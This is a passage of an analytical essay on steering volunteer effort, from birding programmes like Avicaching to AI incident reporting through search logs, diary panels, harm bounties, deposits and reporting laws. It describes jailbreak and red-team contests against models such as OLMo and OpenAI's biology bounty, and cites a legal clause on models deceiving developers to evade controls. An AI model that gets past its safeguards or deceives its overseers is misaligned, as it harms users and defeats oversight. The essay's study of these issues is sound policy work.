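| Bias | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Even with no reward, the model predicts an 86/14 split instead of the earlier 90/10, because it allows for some birders going to other sites on their own. The reward's effect should therefore be measured as the change from 86/14 to 66/34.

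The bias in the last row is the average distance between each site's share and a perfectly even share:

D = (1/n) × Σᵢ |y(i) − 1/n|

Here n is the number of sites. With two sites an even share is 0.5, so the original 90/10 split has a bias of 0.40. Xue and colleagues also used a version that squares each distance, which penalises a few very crowded sites more heavily. Software searched for the set of rewards with the lowest predicted bias. It could use only a few distinct point values, because people are used to those. The organisers updated the points every week but avoided dramatic changes for fear of alienating the birders.

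### What happened in the two counties

From 15 June to 15 September 2015, eBird received 2,522 submissions from the two counties, of which 482 (19.1 per cent) came from Avicaching locations. Cortland, the less-recorded county, had 202 submissions, compared with 87 in the same months of 2013 and 2014 combined. The squared measure of bias was 0.017 in both earlier years and fell to 0.013 in 2015.

Xue and colleagues describe the 19.1 per cent as effort that shifted from crowded places. Some of those visits may have been extra trips, which would fill gaps without reducing visits to the popular sites. The pilot also had no comparison county without a game. The steady bias score in the two earlier years makes a coincidence less likely, but the pilot covered only one summer in two counties next to the Cornell Lab, whose neighbours may well be unusually willing to help it.

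The model predicted birders' choices better than its predecessor. Xue and colleagues compared predictions for trips that they had kept out of the training data, using an error score on which 0 is perfect:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| New model | 0.26 |
| Assumption that birders repeat past habits | 0.36 |
| Random forest, a general-purpose prediction method | 0.37 |
| Older Avicaching model | 0.93 |

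The older model assumed that each birder always picks the best set of sites within a fixed travel budget, so if someone goes to A on 70 per cent of days and B on the rest, it has to treat one of them as the better choice. It did much worse than assuming that nobody would change their habits. The new model's advantage over that assumption was smaller, but predictions based on habits failed at the little-visited sites with rewards, which were the ones the organisers cared about.

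Better coverage also improved the species maps. Xue and colleagues first built a reference map for each of four species from several years of records in both counties. Experts at the Cornell Lab judged these maps close to the truth. The team then mapped the same species from Cortland's 2015 records alone, with and without the Avicaching lists. Adding the lists reduced log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happened, from 0.44 to 0.30 for the ovenbird, from 0.51 to 0.38 for the wood thrush and from 0.48 to 0.41 for the white-throated sparrow. For the house finch, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.46.

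The comparison shows that the new lists helped, but not how much of the gain came from where volunteers made them. The same number of extra lists from Cortland's usual birding spots might also have helped, but Xue and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Later attempts to steer volunteers

Avicaching continued near Ithaca. For the autumn 2016 round, eBird (2016) set out 514 locations along forest trails in three counties to study how birds near roads differ from birds deeper in the woods. Birders earned points only for complete, stationary lists lasting 5 to 60 minutes, and places with fewer past lists were generally worth more. The prizes, five T-shirts or caps, rewarded this observing effort. A separate ranking for the most species seen had no prize.

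FrogID is an Australian Museum project that collects frog records from the public through a phone app. Callaghan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested whether its users would follow a map of priorities (*Experimental evidence that behavioral nudges in citizen science projects can improve biodiversity data*). According to the Australian Museum's *choose your own adventure with frogid*, the researchers invited users in four local government areas of New South Wales to join for a year from spring 2020. Each record earned 1 to 5 points depending on how much its area needed records, and the researchers redrew the map every two weeks.

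Users sent more records from high-priority places and significantly fewer from low-priority ones. The effect was stronger in the two areas that also had a local leaderboard. This is weak evidence for leaderboards, because there were only two areas in each group and any other difference between the places could explain the gap. In an earlier survey, users said they were willing to change where and when they recorded if they knew it mattered. People who join a project to help frogs may need little more than a map showing where records are needed.

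Other projects have used the approach without producing comparable evidence. *DECIDE Tool for recording nature where it matters* (Pocock, 2022) describes a map that shows British butterfly and moth recorders where new records would most improve distribution models. An air-quality project in London, Antwerp, Kassel and Turin gave prizes to some teams for the best coverage across time and place, but *Participatory Patterns in an International Air Quality Monitoring Initiative* (2015) calls the influence of the different incentives only "somewhat visible".

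In *Adaptive sampling by citizen scientists improves species distribution model performance*, Mondain-Monval, Pocock and colleagues (2024) used computer simulation to examine how much volunteers would have to change their habits. They created 50 virtual communities of 50 butterfly-like species across Great Britain, sampled them with the same uneven coverage as real butterfly records, and then redirected varying shares of the new visits. The biggest improvement in the species distribution models came from redirecting the first 1 per cent of visits. Choosing sites with a statistical model worked better than filling gaps on the map. The simulated volunteers went where the researchers sent them and reported everything they detected, which real volunteers may not do.

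### Logging searches for AI harms

An AI incident database could adapt the complete checklist as a search log. A volunteer would first state the scope of the search, for example Portuguese-language news about AI in hiring during May. Afterward, the volunteer would enter the time spent, the sources and search terms, and every qualifying incident found, and confirm that they had left none of those incidents out. A volunteer who found nothing would submit the same log with no incidents listed.

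The scope has to be narrow because there is no agreed list of AI harms like the species list birders have. If one volunteer counts misleading chatbot answers as incidents and another doesn't, the same hour of reading could produce a count of three or zero. A scope of "arrests after a false face match" would leave less room for disagreement than "AI harms".

Volunteers' logs should also include incidents already in AIID, just as birdwatchers list species that others have already reported. If volunteers logged only new incidents, the number logged per hour would fall as the database filled up, even if harm was as common as before.

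Suppose volunteers log 300 hours and find 30 incidents in one year, then log 900 hours and find 60 in the next. The number of incidents doubles, but incidents per hour fall from 0.10 to about 0.07. If a new leaderboard had tripled the hours, readers could tell from the logged hours not to mistake the effect of more searching for a rise in harm. Volunteers tend to find fewer incidents per hour in longer searches, once the obvious stories are gone, so the comparison works best between searches of similar length and scope.

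Keeping a log could take volunteers little work. Atherton alone appears to have sent more than half of AIID's submissions by spring 2026, so one person's log would cover most of the intake. It would also have recorded the hours editors spent on the Kosovan cases in mid-2026, so readers could compare incidents per hour for Kosovo with the rate for another country.

These logs would still not measure how often AI causes harm. There are six filters between a harm and the record, and a search log measures only one of them, capture, the step at which someone picks up a published account. If newspapers lost interest in AI fraud, volunteers would find less per hour while the fraud continued.

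### Rewards for thinly covered subjects

A database of AI harms could adapt Avicaching by replacing its sites with combinations of language, product and sector. Submitting a court case about benefit software reported only in Polish might then earn several times as many points as submitting another English article about a famous deepfake. The points for each combination would fall as the database gained more reports of it.

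The bias measure could compare each language's share of search time with its share of AI users rather than with an even split, because a language with 500 million users should get more time than one with a million. Suppose three languages have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the users and get 90, 8 and 2 per cent of the search time. The average gap between a language's two shares is 0.27. If organisers moved the search time to 70, 18 and 12 per cent, the gap would fall to 0.13.

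Covering a new language is also harder for a volunteer than visiting a new wood in Cortland County. The two-site example can represent this difficulty with a larger bonus for staying put. If the bonus is 6 instead of 3, the same reward at B moves the predicted split only from about 90/10 to 88/12. Machine translation helps, and some AIID submitters already use it, but knowing which local newspapers and courts to check is harder to automate. Recruiting new volunteers would therefore probably improve language coverage more than redirecting existing ones. Moving a current volunteer from deepfakes to court filings in the same language should be much easier.

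Under the proposal, organisers also have to choose whether to award points for reports or for searches. Points for a report from a thinly covered sector give a submitter a reason to stretch a story until it fits that sector. Points for logged searches remove that incentive, but anyone can quickly make up a log of a search that found nothing. An organiser could repeat a random sample of these empty searches to see whether obvious cases turn up, but that would require people who know the language, who are in short supply.

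### Diaries from panels of users

Search logs depend on published stories, and many harms never appear in one. A diary panel would avoid this problem by asking a fixed group of people every week which AI systems they had used, roughly how often, and whether anything harmful had followed. The weekly counts of use would provide the exposure data that incident databases lack. Because everyone would answer on the same schedule, a week with no reported harm would also count as evidence.

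A Finnish project shows the value of a schedule. *A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data* (Ovaskainen, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that records birdsong and identifies the species by machine learning. By late September 2025, 315,609 people, about 5 per cent of Finland's population, had sent at least one recording. People tend to start recording when they hear a bird, so the app also offers a setting that records one minute in every ten for up to 12 hours. The song that prompted someone to turn it on affects the first minute much more than the later ones. A weekly prompt to report AI harms would have a similar effect, because people would answer whether or not something had just gone wrong.

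Birders will keep up a routine for a long time with little material reward. Birding Wire (2026) reports that nearly 9,000 people took up eBird's challenge to average one complete checklist a day throughout 2025, with three pairs of binoculars as randomly drawn prizes. An AI diary could offer a similar lottery with one entry per completed diary, so volunteers would gain nothing by inventing a harm. But the birders were recording their hobby, and few people are as enthusiastic about listing their chatbot use.

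Empty diaries would be difficult to interpret because most honest AI diaries would report no harm. A lazy panel member who ticked "nothing happened" each week would look exactly like a careful one. Birding lists are easier to check, since most outings turn up some birds and a long run of blank lists looks odd. *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management* mentions a project that asked people to report common species alongside the invasive one, partly to see how well recorders were covering the area. A diary could likewise ask about ordinary annoyances, such as a wrong answer that the user caught in time. Someone who used a chatbot daily for six months and recorded no annoyances probably wasn't paying close attention.

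Panels are also too small to find rare harms. If a harm affects 1 person in 50 each year, a panel of 2,000 should record about 40 cases a year. If it affects 1 in 100,000, the same panel would record about one case every 50 years on average. A year without a case would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only harms that affect more than about 1 person in 670 each year. A panel would almost certainly miss a poisoning like the one in Incident 1166, although it might record money lost to bad financial advice.

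### Harms that nobody can be sent to see

An organiser cannot send a volunteer into somebody else's conversation with a chatbot, whereas any birder could drive to a wood in Cortland. In their 2019 essay, Callaghan and colleagues even wanted to keep private land off the map so that the points wouldn't encourage trespassing, and an AI scheme would have more reason to be careful.

Diaries partly answer the objection, since the person keeping the diary is already in the conversation. They still depend on that person noticing the harm, connecting it with AI and being willing to write it down. The man who ate sodium bromide would have reported no harm for most of his three months, because he thought he was improving his diet. Someone encouraged by a chatbot to self-harm might leave the panel, and the diaries would then miss the cases that are most important to record.

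Panel members could instead agree to share the conversations themselves. The Finnish app keeps the raw audio as well as the identification, so researchers can check a recording again when their software improves. With a stored conversation, a doctor could have spotted the bromide before the patient fell ill, or at least confirmed afterward what ChatGPT had told the patient. Sharing conversations would ask far more of people than sharing bird recordings, and those with the most sensitive conversations would be the most likely to refuse.

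Volunteers could also test the systems directly. An organiser could ask 200 people to put set questions about diet or medicines to chatbots, using products and languages that few others test, and to log every answer, including the safe ones. The log would give a rate of dangerous answers per hundred questions. This rate would measure hazard rather than harm, since testers who recognise dangerous advice would not follow it. To estimate harm, a researcher would also need to know how many real users ask these questions and how many believe the answers.

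Some people cannot report even the harms done to them. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that software made the decision, and would honestly write "nothing happened" in every diary. The employer and the software company hold the evidence, and awarding volunteers points does not give them access to it.

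## The case for paying for reports

A company can give outsiders access to its system and pay them for what they find, so that they have a reason to look. In 2021, Twitter gave contestants the model and code behind the tool that cropped photographs for previews, and offered prizes to people who could show that the tool caused harm. A payment for a report that meets stated conditions is called a bounty. Bounties come from software security, where companies pay outsiders who find a weakness in a program and report it before an attacker uses it.

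### Why pay

Finding a serious flaw takes skill and time. The project behind curl, a free program that moves data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published the results on his blog, most recently in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Over the first five and a half years, 27 people received 69 payments, 25 of which went to Harry Sintonen. The best finders knew the rules that internet software has to follow, read curl's source code and looked for places where the code broke those rules. They earned roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a severe one.

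Supporters want AI developers to pay outsiders for reporting harms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended trial bounties for bias and safety problems because few outsiders were examining AI systems for either. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) observed that much of what the public knew about AI harms came from academics and investigative journalists, who had limited access and often met hostility from developers. A bounty gives other people a reason to look for harms and an agreed way to report them.

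The payer can also name the harms it wants found. In 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, ran one contest on factual errors, bias and misleading answers, and another on hateful propaganda images. A bounty can use cash to steer people towards a neglected harm, much as Avicaching used points to steer birdwatchers towards sites with few or no records.

It is less clear how many extra people the money attracts. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an estimate by Sridhar and Ng that the supply of reports typically responds only weakly to the size of the reward. The estimate is based on more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. Google raised some of its rewards in July 2024, and bug counts kept rising through 2025. But *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) cautions that better AI tools for finding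 bugs, and higher rewards at other companies, make it hard to attribute the 2025 increases to Google's higher rewards. Payment may also weaken the motivation of people who would have reported for free, an effect known as crowding out.

### What the rules reward

Scope is the list of things the payer will pay for. Twitter's contest covered a single tool, which the company had already partly withdrawn after users complained of racial bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but called the algorithm relatively unimportant compared with the closed ones that ran the timeline and targeted advertisements.

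The broader safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* covers attacks that hijack an AI agent, leaks of the company's secrets and tricks for evading account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A report of a chatbot gradually deepening a user's delusions over several weeks would probably have trouble qualifying, since nobody knows a specific fix.

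Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the model answer all ten of its forbidden biology and chemistry questions. Five equally capable teams competing for such a prize can each expect $5,000 on average, and fifty teams can each expect $500. People therefore have reason to hurry and to keep half-finished discoveries to themselves. The rule also deprives a record of harms of information it needs about how often a fault causes trouble, because the tenth person to suffer from the same fault gets nothing for reporting it.

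Paying by severity encourages exaggeration. In a talk covered by the Linux and free software news site LWN, Stenberg said the hope of a large reward was "why every report is labeled critical". In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) and neighbouring posts, he writes that researchers almost never understate a problem, and that over the last few years his team could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of submissions below high severity.

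The severity formula also influences whose harms people look for. Twitter's judges gave more points when a harm affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, objected that this discouraged contestants from looking for harm to small groups, such as transgender people.

A fixed price per report encourages people to split one flaw into several reports. This happened in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where visitors looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. As McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI*, the judges wanted evidence of systematic failure but introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts to keep people motivated. A systematic demonstration earned $500, less than eleven single prompts. Contestants began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of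 the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. Humane Intelligence's first contest discouraged this better by grading prompts on their variety as well as their number.

Requiring proof keeps a programme from paying for invented flaws, but it also excludes real ones. OpenAI's safety bounty requires attacks that hijack an agent to work at least half the time. If a programme applied this test to dangerous advice, it would reject a report of an answer that appears once in 1,000 conversations, even though ten million conversations would produce that answer 10,000 times.

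Some proof is also dangerous to produce. Oyama and colleagues describe how reviewers closed the security company GitGuardian's reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack. A programme that demanded proof that a chatbot could push a suicidal person closer to suicide would have the same problem.

### What the AI programmes found

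Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes that paid outsiders to find AI bias. By November 2024 they had found five, all American. OLMo's contest and OpenAI's later programmes had other aims.

| Programme | Money offered | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | $7,000 | 5 winners, about 25 entrants unpaid |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | $16,000 | No published winners found |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | $24,000 | 3 main prizes, plus $250 for each qualifier |
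| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | About $10,000 per contest | Winners named for three contests |
| OLMo at DEF CON, 2024 | $10,000 | 495 participants, 200 reports, $7,400 paid |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2025 | $25,000 top prize | Not given in the announcement |
| OpenAI biology bounty, from July 2026 | $50,000 top prize | Not given in the announcement |

The remaining bias programme, from the bounty platform Bugcrowd, is a private service whose customers set the prizes.

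Contestants had one week to enter Twitter's contest. The organisers said the entries went well beyond race and gender, and that some entrants had no expertise in machine learning. The Algorithmic Justice League criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, which would have shown how the scoring formula worked in practice. The Defense Department ran a six-week contest in which it asked Americans to question a chatbot. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won by showing that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

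The OLMo contest is the most fully documented. Its 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days, and the judges returned most of them at the first check because the flaws were not significant enough. One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks and was angry when the judges rejected them. He then learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. A policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to approve its use for legal advice and showed that the model's advice was sometimes wrong or invented, and the Allen Institute changed the documentation.

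OpenAI's ordinary security bounty has paid for many more findings. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. The announcements of the company's AI safety bounties, however, give rules and prizes but not results. OpenAI doubled the top biology prize in July 2026, but that does not show whether anybody won the earlier one. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) also requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This makes sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but it keeps the findings out of any public record. Twitter let contestants publish their findings after a delay.

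Bounties have their own bias, towards problems that technical people enjoy solving. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners came mainly from quantitative fields, often AI, although four of the five bias programmes were open to the public. At DEF CON, most contestants approached OLMo as hackers would, by trying to get around its safeguards.

### Flaws and harms

In the OLMo contest, a flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside what the model's designers intended, and participants deliberately set out to trigger it. An incident in the AI Incident Database is an event that harmed or nearly harmed someone. A flaw is therefore closer to a hazard than to an incident.

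Flaws and incidents can be closely related, and flaw bounties are most useful for preventing incidents. McGregor and colleagues point to two entries in the AI Incident Database, numbers 541 and 623, in which lawyers filed court documents containing cases that a chatbot had invented. The policy researcher deliberately looked for the same weakness in OLMo and found it, and the new warning in OLMo's documentation might prevent a third incident.

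Contests do little to measure harm. Contestants search for failures and ignore successes, so 200 flaw reports can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter a failure. DEF CON's organisers partly corrected for this by logging every prompt and answer, which let judges catch people who reported only the failures. But even a complete log covers only the questions that hackers asked over two days in Las Vegas.

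The programmes also did not pay people for having been harmed. The Algorithmic Justice League complained that Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the users who had first raised concerns about its cropping tool in 2020. The prizes went to people who could measure the harm those users had noticed. A bounty for real harms could correct that, but it would also pay people to invent harms or even deliberately cause them. This risk is smaller for security reports, because a maintainer can usually test whether a flaw exists.

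### Junk at curl

Even with that advantage, curl's paid programme drew many useless reports. In its first five and a half years it received 477 reports, of which 15.4 per cent described real vulnerabilities and 19.4 per cent ordinary bugs. Most of the rest were so poor that the team dismissed them within minutes. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5 per cent. Reporters were sending long, convincing accounts of flaws that AI tools had made up, and other reports also got worse.

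Each report took up three or four people on a team of seven, for half an hour to three hours each. If three people spend half an hour each on a report, the team spends about 10 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15 per cent of reports are real, and 30 when 5 per cent are.

Penalties did not help much. HackerOne lowered the reputation of people who sent bad reports, but those people could open new accounts. LWN reports that Stenberg also asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming reduced the problem but did not end it. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

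The change seemed to work at first. The number of reports had dropped substantially by late February, although Stenberg noted in *curl security moves again* (2026) that moving the reporting page from HackerOne to GitHub might also have discouraged people from reporting. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payment. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had gone, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities.

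Removing the money probably explains only part of this improvement. HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, did not see the rise in reports that curl saw earlier, so payment alone did not cause it. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects confirmed the later improvement in an informal poll that Stenberg ran, which suggests that AI tools had become better at finding real flaws. Almost every report that curl received in spring 2026 involved AI, and so did many of the bad ones in 2025.

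Better reports created a different burden. In *ignore the slop* (2026) and related posts, Stenberg describes more than one report a day and a workload that worried his wife. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and since 26 October it has asked people to file minor ones in public so that others can help assess them. In November, a scanning service from Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs and one described the problem backwards.

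By late 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in almost seven years of paid reporting. This weakens the case for paying people to search, at least where software can search cheaply. Reviewers' time is now the scarcer resource. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that programmes will pay for well-prepared reports that reduce the cost of repair, rather than for suspected vulnerabilities.

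Junk could be harder to filter out of AI harm reports than out of software bug reports. The maintainers of curl can run the code that comes with a report to see whether it breaks the program, but an editor who receives a fluent account of a chatbot's bad medical advice, with a screenshot, has no code to run.

### What a deposit costs

Sending junk reports is profitable when they cost little to write and reviewers occasionally accept one. Suppose a bounty is $500, a made-up report costs $0.50 to produce, and reviewers accept 1 in 100. The sender then receives an average of $5 per report, or $4.50 after costs, which comes to $4,500 for a thousand reports.

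A deposit can remove the profit. Cantina, a bounty platform, makes researchers stake money on each submission and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI work. If a sender loses the deposit whenever reviewers reject a report, junk stops paying once

deposit > (p × bounty − cost) ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the chance that reviewers accept junk. With the figures above, that is $4.50 ÷ 0.99, or about $4.55.

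How much a deposit burdens an honest reporter depends on how well reviewers can recognise junk. Suppose reviewers accept a quarter of honest reports, because the rest are mistaken or can't be proven. Without a deposit, each honest report earns $125 on average, before subtracting the value of the reporter's time.

| Chance that reviewers accept junk | Deposit needed | Honest reporter's average earnings |
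|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.55 | $122 |
| 5% | $25.79 | $106 |
| 20% | $124.38 | $32 |

When reviewers can hardly tell junk reports from honest ones, the deposit needed to stop junk takes most of what honest reporters would have earned. Someone who spent an afternoon gathering evidence might well decide not to submit it. Cantina refunds deposits on rejected reports made in good faith, which helps, but someone has to judge good faith from the same text.

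The average also doesn't show who can afford to pay. A professional who files fifty reports can treat lost deposits as a business expense, but someone who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam has one report and may have no money to spare. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl partly because it would keep out some people with real findings, and because handling payments and refunds across borders is a lot of work.

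Oyama and colleagues modelled what happens when deposits, proof requirements and similar rules raise the cost of reporting software flaws through a platform. Researchers join only if they expect to earn more than they spend, while attackers bear none of the cost because they never use the platform. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, and attackers found more of the flaws before researchers did. The rules raised the software company's total costs by 9 per cent if reading reports cost it nothing, and saved it money only when reading reports was expensive enough. The threshold depends on the model's invented units, but the trade-off would apply to AI harms as well, because harm would continue while fewer people reported it.

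### Paying when nobody can check

Economists have looked for ways to reward honesty when the truth is unknown. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays each witness according to how well their report predicts another witness's report.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a chatbot has a dangerous fault in its diet advice. Two testers each ask it a question. Each has an 80 per cent chance of getting a dangerous answer if the fault exists and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. A tester who gets a dangerous answer should think there is an 80 per cent chance of a fault. The chance that the other tester also got a dangerous answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. For a tester who gets a safe answer, the chance that the other got a dangerous one is 32 per cent.

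The organiser turns each report into one of these predictions and pays

$10 × (1 − (x − q)²)

where q is 0.68 if the tester reports danger and 0.32 if not, and x is 1 if the other tester reports danger and 0 otherwise. Someone who saw a dangerous answer expects $7.82 for saying so and $6.53 for denying it, as long as the other tester is honest. The organiser never needs to see either conversation.

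If both testers always report danger, though, each earns $8.98 without asking the chatbot anything. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a method that deals with this by giving each person several items to judge. It pays two people when they agree on an item they both judged and subtracts a penalty when their reports on different items agree. With the same figures, honest testers agree 68 per cent of the time about the same chatbot and 50 per cent about different ones. If the reward and the penalty are both $10, they earn $1.80 on average. Testers who always report danger earn nothing, because they always agree and the penalty cancels the reward.

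Either method could suit a panel whose members test the same products or label the same transcripts. Both need witnesses who saw related things, and usually only the user sees a private conversation with a chatbot.

An organiser could compare a victim with some other user of the same chatbot, but this is nearly useless when harms are rare. If one person's report of harm raises the chance that the next user will report harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the advantage of telling the truth under the first formula is the payment scale multiplied by the square of the difference, 0.001². The organiser would have to raise the payment scale from $10 to $1 million to make honesty worth $1 more than silence. A simpler scheme that paid people for agreeing would reward the victim for saying that nothing had happened, since almost everyone else would say the same.

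A lone witness can still offer evidence, and a bounty could pay for a saved conversation with an AI system rather than a description of one. Under that rule, the man who ate sodium bromide would have been paid only if he had saved his conversation.

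## The case for required reports and surveys

The doctors who treated the bromide poisoning never saw the conversation behind it, and no rule required OpenAI to look for it. People who favour required reporting see this as the basic weakness of any scheme that relies on voluntary reports. They argue that companies, employers and hospitals hold most of the evidence of AI harm, so the law should make them hand it over. Many victims never tell any of these bodies, so researchers should also survey a sample of the public.

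### One scheme with three kinds of report

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed such a scheme in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for CSET, the Georgetown University centre whose harm taxonomy AIID uses. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report others, under clear guidelines, to an agency or a professional body. The public, journalists and watchdogs could report easily through a separate channel, much as they can through AIID today. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents, as accident investigators do in transport.

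Dixon and Frase wanted to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting because each has gaps on its own. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. Mandatory reporting covers only what lawmakers thought to list, and citizens can report only what they can see. To keep reports comparable, one national authority would set the minimum information each must include, and individual agencies could ask for more.

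They left the details to later work, including which incidents a company must report. According to Sidhu and colleagues, their answer in 2025 was that companies should have to report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses. That would catch small harms that add up, but someone would have to read the reports, and curl's security team struggled with little more than one report a day.

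*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, pesticides and nuclear power. It identifies seven choices that designers of any scheme have to make.

| Choice | Options | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Companies that expect penalties hide mistakes |
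| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Several companies may each know part of the story |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Publishing a security flaw can help attackers |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Only experts can find some hazards |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Nobody agrees on what an incident is |
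| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity protects staff but hinders follow-up |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Methods for investigating AI failures are immature |

The design of a reporting system depends largely on whether its purpose is learning or accountability. Few systems serve both, because a company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that a country may need a separate system for each. A regulator would receive the compulsory reports, and a body with no power to punish would receive the confidential ones. One drawback is that the same harm may appear in both systems, with no name to link the two records.

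Compulsory schemes also tend to cover only deaths, serious injuries and similar events. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed no one, so a duty to report only serious harm would have missed most of the warnings.

### What the law requires now

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
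|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
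| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the wording of the European duty. The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, but it must report sooner once it has established a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

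Article 73's incident-reporting duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment does not postpone Article 73 by name, but the duty will have little effect until the law classifies some systems as high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives the two later dates for incident reporting.

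Most systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a maker can even sell new units of an unchanged model without being covered. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and never be subject to the duty.

Since August 2025, a separate European rule has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Wei and Heim also count China, where generative AI services must report "illegal content" to the government, although illegal content is not the same as harm.

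The two American laws cover rarer events. Under California's definition, which New York has adopted, a company must report:

- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

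California treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These definitions leave out most everyday harms. Neither state requires a report when a scammer uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, a student makes a fake nude image of a classmate, or police wrongly arrest someone after a false face match. Europe's rules will cover more, because they treat some police and welfare systems as high-risk, so a future case like the Dutch childcare scandal might well be reportable. A European case like the bromide poisoning might count under the AI Office duty as serious harm to health, but only if the company heard about it and accepted that its chatbot had played a part.

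Congress is considering a voluntary scheme. On 18 June 2026 three members introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a national database of AI flaws, with voluntary reporting. For actual incidents, the agency would only gather experts to consider whether voluntary tracking was useful and worth the cost.

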